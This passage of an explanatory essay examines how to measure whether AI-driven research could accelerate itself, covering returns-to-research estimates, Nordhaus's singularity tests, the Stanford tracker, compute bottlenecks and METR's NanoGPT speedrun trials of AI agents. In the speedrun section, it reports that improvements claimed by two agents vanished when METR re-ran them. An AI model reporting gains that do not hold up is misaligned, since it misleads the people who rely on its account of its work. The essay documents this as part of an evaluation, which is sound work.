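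The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is a product of factors. A 1% error in any factor changes the product by 1%, so the factor with the largest proportional uncertainty ranks first. One factor is the response of research effort to AI capability. As in the earlier example with company accounts, it equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers times γ, the value of extra capability relative to extra copies. Earlier research implies a γ between 0.15 and 0.3 when capability is measured on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no data on the spending share.

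Suppose, for illustration, that the share could be anywhere from 2% to 20%. That is a tenfold uncertainty, compared with a twofold uncertainty in γ. If every value within each range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, knowing the share exactly would remove 92% of the variance in the logarithm of their product, and knowing γ exactly would remove 8%. A company could resolve the larger uncertainty by publishing one figure from its accounts. Spending shares are among the data the economists most want, along with the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies and direct measures of how much AI contributes to research.

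The precision of the measurement matters too. A measurement as uncertain as existing knowledge halves the variance of the estimate, while one twice as uncertain removes only a fifth of it. Cost can then change which measurements are worth making first. To learn how well labour substitutes for experiment compute, a company could give teams random amounts of each, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it could instead ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would be much less reliable, but even a poor measurement can be worth having when a parameter is this uncertain.

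The quantity that best separates two hypotheses may differ from the one people want to forecast. In the earlier example of a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerated without limit in the Cobb-Douglas case and only for a time when labour and compute were complements. With the same standard error of 0.25, the length of the second doubling would separate the two cases with a ratio of only 1.02. The fifth doubling would give a ratio of about 22, but it would finish four to five years after the start. Spending shares would separate the cases several doublings earlier. Once AI has doubled the research workforce, experiment compute should account for 18% of research spending if the inputs are complements and still 10% in the Cobb-Douglas case. An estimate accurate to three percentage points would then give a typical ratio of about 40, provided the company spends its money efficiently.

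### The cost of late evidence

Evidence is useful for policy only if it arrives while people can still act on it. In the illustration with r = 1.5 and full automation, an observer needs the first two doublings of A to measure the change in growth, so the ratio of 12 is available only after about 20 months, halfway through the idealised 41-month takeoff. A government that needs a year to pass a law may do better to act on a ratio of 3 that is available before the takeoff begins.

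Returns to research are also easiest to measure before takeoff. Dividing the growth rate of A by that of research effort gives r only while A grows at a steady rate. If progress is accelerating, part of the effect of recent effort has yet to appear in the growth rate, so the ratio understates r. For example, if β is one, research effort triples every year and the growth rate of A rises by 20% a year, a true r of 1.1 would appear as about 0.93. Someone who relied on the ratio would wrongly conclude that acceleration could not sustain itself.

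### Nordhaus's tests of the whole economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) used a growth model to derive a list of observable signs of a singularity, which he defined as economic growth above 20% a year. The modelled economy produces output from labour and information capital, meaning computers, software and similar assets.

The key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information capital can replace other inputs. If it is above one, information capital accounts for a growing share of production as it gets cheaper, and growth accelerates. If it is below one, growth eventually depends on the inputs that improve slowly. In one simulation with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10% more productive each year, growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years.

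Nordhaus derived six signs from this model and added one from the demand side of the economy. He checked all seven against American data.

| What an approaching singularity should bring | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose productivity rises fastest | Shifts in spending slightly reduced growth, by at most about 0.1% a year | Failed |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Growth averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | Failed |
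| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Passed |
| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster relative to wages | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | Failed |
| The stock of capital grows rapidly relative to output | It shrank slowly relative to output | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% of capital in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012, though the share of computers fell after 1990 | Passed |
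| Wage growth accelerates | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | Failed |

In his simulation, growth reaches 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. He extended the recent rise in capital's share in a straight line and estimated that it would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital suggested a date more than a century away. He called such projections primitive, and they are particularly weak here because they assume that the trend will not accelerate, which is the point in dispute.

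Nordhaus recognised that some of the tests separate the hypotheses better than others. His model's central prediction is faster productivity growth, but he considered this weak evidence because many other things can cause it. He thought the capital share was a cleaner test, though it also has other explanations, including housing and measurement error. Passing a test is evidence for a singularity only to the extent that the result would have been less likely without one.

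The five failures are limited in a different way, because Nordhaus's equations include substitution between inputs but no AI that improves AI. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the paper, points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that information capital was not taking over the American economy by 2014, but very weak evidence about a feedback loop inside AI research that might start later. Someone who expected a sudden jump after 2025 would have predicted the same unremarkable statistics as someone who expected none. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objected that Nordhaus used a small amount of short-term data and a rather opinionated model.

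In the journal version of the paper, Nordhaus (2021) replaced the tests of wages and capital prices with two others, one on how easily capital replaces labour and one on productivity growth missing from official accounts. He still concluded that the singularity was not near.

### The Stanford re-run

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) continues this work with data updated monthly. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's six later indicators (productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital) and added others, such as interest rates and energy use. In July 2026, two of the twelve indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence, and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation", and growth in output and productivity was still within its normal range.

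The lab dropped one of Nordhaus's tests because its direction was ambiguous. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output. The Stanford economists agree that this could happen early on, but they expect each unit of capital eventually to produce more output, which would lower the ratio of capital to output. If two serious models of the same event predict opposite changes in this ratio, the test cannot count clearly for or against the event. Its failure, one of the five in 2015, should therefore probably carry much less weight.

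The lab grades each indicator by fixed rules. It fits a trend to data up to 2019, usually from 1997, simulates how the indicator might have moved if the trend had stayed flat since 2010, and compares the latest values with the simulations. A value in the top 5% counts as strong evidence, and the next 15% as mild. If nothing had changed, two or three of the twelve indicators would count as at least mild evidence by chance. Six did, but three of those measure closely related shares of software and computing equipment, so the six are not separate pieces of evidence.

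These grades measure how surprising a value would be without a transformation, but a likelihood ratio also requires the probability of that value with one. The ratio also depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continued upward trends that predate modern AI. Their present values are surprising if the baseline is a flat line since 2010, but expected if it is a continuation of the old trends, in which case the ratio is close to one. The lab wrote in an earlier version of the page that indicators consistent with takeoff do not prove that explosive growth is coming.

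The tracker is also designed to follow direct economic effects, which appear late, instead of more speculative leading indicators. This makes its readings easier to interpret, but an acceleration confined to AI research might not appear in them for years.

### When several parameter values fit the same data

Sometimes no amount of data of one kind can separate two hypotheses. Statisticians then say that the data do not identify the parameters. In the worked example, the trend depends only on the product s(r − 1). This product is 0.05 both when s = 0.1 and r = 1.5 and when s = 0.5 and r = 1.1, so the early bend in the trend is the same. But full automation would bring much faster acceleration in the first case.

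Steady past growth has the same problem with λ and β, since it determines only their ratio. An interruption in the growth of research effort would help separate them. If A had been tripling every year and research effort suddenly stopped growing, then a year later A's growth rate would have fallen to 48% of its former value if β is 1, and to 65% if β is 0.5. Without such an interruption, or an experiment that creates one, a modeller can only run the forecast with every combination of λ and β that fits the data, because using only the best-fitting one would hide the most important uncertainty.

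Running several models with different structures also helps. If models with and without a compute bottleneck give the same answer, the answer doesn't depend on that disputed assumption. Otherwise, the bottleneck is the next thing to measure.

### When every candidate is wrong

A likelihood ratio only compares hypotheses with each other, so it can strongly favour one that fits the data badly. Suppose log g rises by 1.2 over one doubling in the fully automated example. This is more than three standard errors above the prediction for r = 1.5, and even further above the prediction for r = 0.7. The ratio in favour of r = 1.5 is about 23,000, so someone who considered only these two values would become almost certain of a hypothesis that the data contradict.

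A reserve hypothesis guards against this mistake. It stands for "something else is going on", and it spreads its prediction over a wide range. Suppose the reserve has a prior probability of 10%, the two values of r share the rest equally, and the reserve predicts a change centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. After the observation of 1.2, the reserve's probability rises to about 90%. After an ordinary observation of 0.35, it falls to about 4%. The width and the 10% are matters of judgement, but leaving the reserve out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. A rise in the reserve's probability is a reason to look for a missing mechanism or a measurement error before drawing any conclusion about r.

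### When the model is adjusted after the fact

With enough free parameters, a model can fit almost any history. A forecaster can add a bottleneck when a predicted acceleration does not appear, or a new source of growth when a predicted slowdown does not. Either change may be right, but a result is not evidence for a model that could have fit the opposite result just as easily.

GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the wider economy, predicts explosive growth in many scenarios, and critics can always point to a bottleneck it leaves out. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI grants that no single model can include every bottleneck, but warns that adding more and more of them to make the results less extreme may just force the model to produce the answer someone wanted.

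Modelers should write down their predictions before the data arrive. A useful prediction specifies the quantity, how and when it will be measured, and probabilities for the whole range of possible results. It should also state what change in AI's share of research or in computing power would invalidate the comparison, so that neither side can use such a change as an excuse later. Modelers can still revise a model after a surprising result, but they must then test the revised version against observations they have not yet seen. The Stanford tracker partly meets this standard. Its creators chose the indicators and thresholds after seeing data up to 2026, so the current grades describe the past. Later grades will be a fairer test if the rules stay the same.

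## Records of research input and output

Companies and universities were recording how much effort they put into a technology and how much it improved long before AI could do research. These records give the most direct estimates of r, the returns to research. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, because the growth in effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

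*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research input with output for many industries, products and firms. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. Its best-known case is the computer chip, whose density doubled about every two years for decades. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier draft, research productivity in semiconductors was falling by about 6.8% a year.

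This finding shows that β is above zero, which is a much weaker claim than that r is below one. A doubling every two years is a growth rate of about 35% a year, and effort must have risen by about 6.8% a year to offset the falling productivity. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, cite similar estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, though they warn that both may be too high.

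The American economy as a whole is at the other extreme, with an r of about 0.27. From 1948 to 2014, its total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) grew by 1.41% a year, while research input grew by 5.15%. The answer for AI therefore depends heavily on whether AI software resembles chips or the whole economy.

### When growth has not been steady

As the previous section showed, this division understates r when progress is speeding up. When progress is slowing down, it overstates r.

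Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a large error of this kind in computer chess. They measured output by the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, and input by the number of tests its developers ran each day on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4. But when they fitted Jones's equation to 255 measurements, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

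The gap arises because the simple division assumes a constant growth rate, while the fitted exponents imply that Stockfish's growth rate was falling. With λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, so its growth rate should have been falling by about 16% a year.

They also refitted the productivity data that Bloom and colleagues had used. The new estimate of r was about 0.25, close to the original 0.32, but it assumes that research has some positive effect. The data alone could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research input had no effect on productivity. Research input and productivity rise so smoothly together that 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. This seriously limits forecasts of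 takeoff speed, even where the ratio of the exponents is fairly well known.

### Estimates for AI software

For most kinds of software, researchers know only an average rate of improvement over several years. Erdil and colleagues therefore started from a very broad prior for r, with a median of one and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on that average. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject.

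| Field | Record of output | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Training efficiency doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Data efficiency doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | Efficiency doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
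| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | Efficiency doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has the weakest basis. Its two-year doubling time comes from combining a paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual doubling time for hardware. The vision estimate has a better source, a study of more than a hundred models in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), but its interval includes values above and below one.

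Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the same method to language models, using the number of papers on natural language processing. Their central estimate was again above one, and higher than those for vision and reinforcement learning, but the three intervals are wide and overlap considerably. They acknowledge that the exponents behind these ratios look unrealistic. In all four fields in the table, for example, the median λ is above one, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. They hope the ratio is still about right even if the individual exponents are wrong.

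Forethought's estimate starts from the vision figure of 1.4. Eth and Davidson raise it by up to a factor of two for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as fine-tuning and faster running. They allow perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency measures miss, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. All three adjustments are judgements, and together they affect the estimate more than the initial measurement does.

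### An estimate from company budgets

To avoid counting papers, Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers between 2022 and 2025. Measured in natural logarithms, compute grew by 1.3 a year (a factor of about 3.7) and staff by 0.85 (a factor of about 2.3).

To combine the two, they needed the elasticity of research effort to compute. In a competitive market this equals compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, a share of 59%. A fuller calculation, which counts only research staff but includes equity and a broader set of research costs, gives about 75%. They used the average, 0.67, so research effort grew at

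0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

With efficiency growing at 1.1, r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.95.

If AI supplies the labour and the stock of chips stays fixed, the Cobb-Douglas form requires r times the exponent on labour to exceed one. Here the product is 0.33 × 0.95, or about 0.3. Davidson and Houlden's simulation used a median of 1.2 for this quantity, about four times as high.

Forethought doubts that such a large cut is warranted, because better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, they could run many more experiments on the same chips. But algorithms were already reducing the compute needed per experiment during the period OpenAI's record covers. If the reduction counts as extra input, past research effort grew at 0.67 × (1.3 + 1.1) + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.89 a year, and r falls to 0.58. This estimate needs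 no further cut, but it is still below one. In the Cobb-Douglas form, both ways of counting always put r on the same side of the threshold. Needing less compute per experiment therefore helps only if AI reduces that need, or makes experiments more informative, faster than past progress did.

### How fast algorithms improve

The growth of efficiency itself is the larger uncertainty in this calculation. Older estimates for language models cluster around a threefold improvement a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three such estimates, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. In February 2026, Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* was about tenfold a year, accounting for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

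The next table repeats the company calculation with different growth rates and leaves everything else the same.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | r | r with compute fixed (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

With compute fixed, r exceeds one only if efficiency improves about 33-fold a year. If Ho's interval describes a log-normal distribution, the probability of growth that fast is about 17%. When compute also keeps growing, the probability that r exceeds one is about 82%. Whether compute is held fixed therefore matters at least as much as the disputed growth rate.

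Estimates of the growth rate vary widely because public data are sparse. One method tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance over time, often using only a handful of models. Epoch AI notes that this has occasionally produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold growth a year. The other method fits a statistical model to compute, capability and release date, but it may assume that every lab has equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption in one of Ho's papers could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

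Researchers also disagree about what the estimates measure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest depends on the size of the training run. In their experiments, a modern Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM architecture at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A company that trained larger models would have recorded rising efficiency even without new ideas. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23.

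Better data is another possible source of the gains. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates the gains at only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed. If larger computers and better data produced most of the measured improvement, an r calculated by attributing all of it to research effort is too high for a future in which the number of chips stays fixed.

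### Whether labour can replace experiment compute

The cut to a third assumes the Cobb-Douglas form, in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly one. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

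They followed the definition of σ and measured how strongly compute per employee responded when wages rose relative to the price of compute.

σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when the input was research compute, so labour could replace compute quite easily. It was −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when the input was the number of near-frontier experiments. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more labour would bring no progress without more experiments.

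The answers differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because training runs grew so large. Companies shifted their spending towards compute as its price fell, which is what they would do if it could replace labour. They also devoted a growing share of spending to experiments even as the price of each one rose faster than wages, as they would if they could not do without them.

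Neither version is clearly right. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the correct input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not change the estimate, but doing so changes the estimate completely. The experiment version, however, has worse data. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company in every year. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

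The first estimate is also less certain than its standard error implies. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of compute. The paper describes the results of its checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below one implies that compute eventually stops a software-only acceleration. The 0.89 estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so it is also consistent with the Cobb-Douglas form, in which the value is exactly one.

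Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* illustrates that a temporary acceleration could still be large if σ is slightly below one. With σ at about 0.83, unlimited AI labour speeds up software progress about 30-fold before a shortage of compute stops further gains. With σ near zero, there would be almost no acceleration. The company records are compatible with either outcome, so they do little to distinguish temporary from self-sustaining acceleration.

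### Errors in the records

Research effort is hard to measure because ideas cross the boundaries of companies and fields. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections, shortcuts between a network's layers that came from computer vision research. Measuring effort by language papers or OpenAI's payroll would miss the vision researchers or everyone in universities, respectively. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than they have at the companies, so including them would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. But they note that outside ideas may be less useful to the leading companies because nobody has tested them at the largest scale.

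Paper counts can bias estimates of r in either direction. A narrow count in a young field starts from a small base and grows quickly, which makes r look too low. The vision estimate implies that the number of authors was growing by nearly 90% a year, much faster than computer science as a whole could have grown. Paper counts also omit compute. If the compute available for experiments grew faster than the number of authors, as it did relative to staff at OpenAI, research effort rose faster than the count and r looks too high.

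Epoch AI suggests that better data may account for most software progress, and that much of this data comes from specialist suppliers such as Surge AI, which has revenue of more than $1 billion. Neither the paper counts nor OpenAI's payroll includes these suppliers' work. If it grew faster than the inputs that researchers did count, leaving it out also makes r look too high.

Small, well-defined projects avoid some of these problems. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, so the effort and the improvement belong to the same task. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. This is the cost at one point, but r depends on how quickly the cost rises as the easy improvements run out.

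Even a perfect record would cover only the range of effort that people have tried. Jones wrote his equation for economies in which research input grows by a few per cent a year, and modellers now apply it to a million AI researchers who appear almost at once. The equation sets no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so infinitely many excellent researchers would produce infinite progress in five minutes, even though their experiments would still take time to run. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the equation might vastly overstate the initial speed-up, and they think we would now learn more from experiments than from further statistical analysis of old records.

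The direction of the error is less clear if AI researchers become smarter as well as more numerous. Greater intelligence might contribute far more than extra copies, which would raise the effective r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower the effective r. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency from capability and requires an elasticity for each, and an r estimated from human research provides neither.

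### Jumps in past technologies

All these estimates average over many improvements, so they provide little evidence about sudden jumps. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers introduced a neural network to evaluate positions. Jumps that large were uncommon in simulations of the model that Erdil and colleagues fitted to Stockfish's record, even though the model allows for them.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for discontinuities in the history of technology. It defines a moderate discontinuity as a jump equal to 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and a large one as a jump equal to at least 100 years. It calls a discontinuity robust if it also clearly departs from the past trend. The investigation's 21 case studies covered 38 trends, of which 20 had at least one moderate or large discontinuity and 15 had a large one.

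The count falls when it includes only clear cases. In an update on 37 of the trends, Grace (2020) reported ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities and another five that caused moderate ones. Large jumps do happen, but these figures overstate how common they are in technology generally. The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous, many of them from questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019), and people naturally suggested the dramatic ones. The trends also cover long periods, so the chance of a jump in any one decade is much lower than the share of trends that ever had one.

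Measuring jumps in years makes them hard to compare across technologies. In the record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic, AI Impacts (2015) counts Columbus's second voyage, at 5.8 knots, as a jump of 1,465 years. The R-7 missile of 1957 counts as a jump of only about 500 years, although it reached about 10,000 knots, roughly 35 times the speed of the airliner that set a record in 1945. The trend was much steeper by then, so the same number of years required a far larger improvement.

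AI's trend is even steeper. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a ten-year jump means a 59,000-fold improvement, and at tenfold a year, a ten-billion-fold one. A hundredfold improvement overnight would equal only two to four years of progress, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity. Yet it could turn a system that helps researchers into one that replaces them. A low rate of discontinuities by this measure is therefore only weak evidence against the kind of jump that Yudkowsky expects. The earlier technologies also couldn't do research on themselves, so their history is a better guide to the effect of a single invention than to what happens when AI crosses a threshold for self-improvement.

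## Controlled experiments on research and compute

An elasticity can be measured only when one input changes while the others stay fixed, and at AI companies all of them have changed. OpenAI's compute and staff grew together, so researchers cannot tell from its records how much progress the same staff would have made with half the chips. In an experiment, researchers can change one input at a time and measure the effect directly, but so far they have mostly done this with very small models.

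### Gains that grow with the training run

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small modern Transformer and changed one component at a time, testing activation functions, ways of encoding word positions, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers (the rules for updating a model's weights). Most changes made less than a twofold difference to the compute needed, and the choice of learning-rate schedule hardly mattered.

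The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects, including the switch from the older LSTM architecture, gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Multiplying published improvements will therefore tend to overstate progress.

They then trained models with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters to see whether the gains depend on scale. In the revised version of their paper, the part of the prediction error that training can remove fell as C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. At equal error, the Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A Transformer with four components reverted to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern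 one, so those refinements help by roughly the same factor at every size tested.

Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 gives the following breakdown. The shares are of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Estimated gain | Share of explained progress |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |

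The total is about 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. This total is very uncertain because the experiments stopped nearly five orders of magnitude below the compute of 2023. If the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 operations, the total falls to 485-fold when the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller and rises to 35,860-fold when it is 25% larger. In either case, the first two changes account for most of the explained gain.

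This counts against a software-only acceleration because training runs stop growing when the stock of chips is fixed, so improvements that are worth more in larger runs stop gaining value. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates, from an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 operations. Using the slower rate in the calculation from OpenAI's budget lowers r from 0.95 to about 0.56. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from a single change, the switch to Transformers.

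The measured rate also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers, all with the same further improvement, which doubles efficiency at every size. The series gains about 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing after the initial doubling compared with ordinary Transformers. An estimate of how fast A grows therefore means little without a stated baseline algorithm.

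### Whether researchers could have found other improvements

Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies looked for methods suited to large runs because their compute was growing. Gundlach's experiments cannot test this explanation because they cover only the methods that people found. A better test is to hold the hardware constant and see whether people still find improvements.

The NanoGPT speedrun comes close to doing so, because its contestants train to the same target on the same eight graphics chips. According to METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026), they cut the training time by 57% between January 2025 and April 2026, mostly with original ideas. By my arithmetic, speed doubled about every 12 months, for roughly $200,000 worth of labour. So there were still many improvements to find at small scale, which supports the reply. But contestants can tune everything to one target, and some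 of their gains come from using the chips better rather than from more efficient learning.

METR also found that a 1% improvement took about the same amount of labour throughout this period. In Jones's equation, this implies a β near zero, meaning that ideas did not get harder to find while speed doubled. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Two contestants said the remaining ideas were getting harder to find, but their own tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate. The effort figures are also weak, because most are a language model's estimates of the hours based on the code, and those estimates agreed poorly with the contestants' own.

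Forethought points out that scale-dependence could also raise the probability of an explosion. If larger computers make new kinds of improvement possible, a software-only acceleration that starts after several more years of hardware growth might have far more improvements to find than past experience suggests. This seems possible, but it means that estimates based on the past could be too high or too low, and it gives no reason to expect that larger computers will make many new improvements possible.

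### Agents and people with the same budget

The speedrun also lets researchers compare AI agents with people. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human produce the same improvement. The agent produces more improvement than the human at budgets below this horizon and less at budgets above it.

METR gave six models the speedrun's record program from March 2026, which trained in about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. The agents had 32 graphics chips for experiments, which accounted for roughly 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR then re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, because training times vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that only look faster.

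The gains reported by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared in these re-runs. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work.

These figures depend heavily on what it costs for humans to achieve a 1% improvement, which METR puts at $2,500. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if the true cost is $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000. METR argues that the ranking of models is more reliable than the dollar amounts, and the two best models do have similar horizons under each assumption.

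The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from the two best models good enough to accept, but described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, most of them combinations of a few settings. It also used its training logs to find where time was being lost, then rewrote the program that feeds data to the chips, a change the maintainer liked. METR concludes that agents working alone had so far had a minimal effect on progress in the speedrun. METR did not test people and agents working together, which could have a much larger effect.

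### The apple-picking model

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why, if an agent can find $3,300 worth of improvements in one run, two runs would not find twice as much. They compare improvements to apples on a tree, where people can reach every apple, though slowly, while a robot picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches.

Let q be the share of improvements within the agent's reach, h and a the rates at which people and agents find improvements per dollar, and x_H and x_A the amounts spent on each. The share that nobody has found is

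q · e^(−h·x_H − a·x_A) + (1 − q) · e^(−h·x_H)

Suppose that the agent can reach 30% of the improvements and finds them five times as fast per dollar as people do. With a suitable choice of h, the shares found are:

| Budget | People alone | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 9.5% | 11.8% |
| $23,000 | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| $100,000 | 63% | 29.8% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is $23,000. With another $23,000, the agent would find only a further 6.5% of the improvements, while people would find another 16%. A company should therefore start with the agent and switch to people once they would find more per extra dollar, which is after about $11,000 here.

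In most models of automated research, AI speeds up or replaces people, so better AI makes progress permanently faster. In this model, each new agent produces a burst of progress, after which people continue at their old pace from a better starting point. The acceleration is therefore temporary even without a shortage of compute. If new agents are released often, the bursts could look like a smooth, faster trend, and data on the trend alone would not show that each burst had ended.

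Cunningham and Shetty also work out when the bursts would sustain themselves. Improvements to AI research can extend the next agent's reach. If finding 1% more of all improvements extends that reach by 1.5 percentage points, and each point of reach makes another 0.8% of improvements available, each burst is 1.2 times as large as the last, without human help. If each point makes only 0.5% available, each burst is smaller than the last. Whether the bursts sustain themselves therefore depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the present agent's reach, which nobody has measured.

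METR's results fit the model only partly. The two oldest agents soon stopped improving, as the model predicts. But three of the newer ones were still improving after several thousand dollars of spending, and each doubling of the budget added a roughly similar amount of progress. Their returns diminished but reached no clear ceiling within the budget. The record program already contained some work by AI, which in this model leaves less for the next agent to find.

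Agents have done better on programs that people had optimised less thoroughly. Cunningham and Shetty describe a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tried about 700 changes in two days, kept about 20 and cut the time to train a model comparable to GPT-2 by about 11%. Google's AlphaEvolve sped up an important program used to train Gemini models by 23%. People tend to publish successes like these and not failures, so these examples are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they do it.

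METR could repeat its test with each new generation of models, on several unfamiliar problems, to tell temporary acceleration from self-sustaining acceleration. Shrinking or constant gains would favour temporary acceleration. Steadily growing gains would be some evidence for self-sustaining acceleration, but not proof, because a faster NanoGPT does not improve the agents themselves. If takeoff comes as a sudden jump, gains should stay small for several generations until one agent finds most of the remaining improvements.

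### Trials of people working with AI

Most researchers use AI as an assistant, so how much it helps them currently matters more than what agents do alone. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

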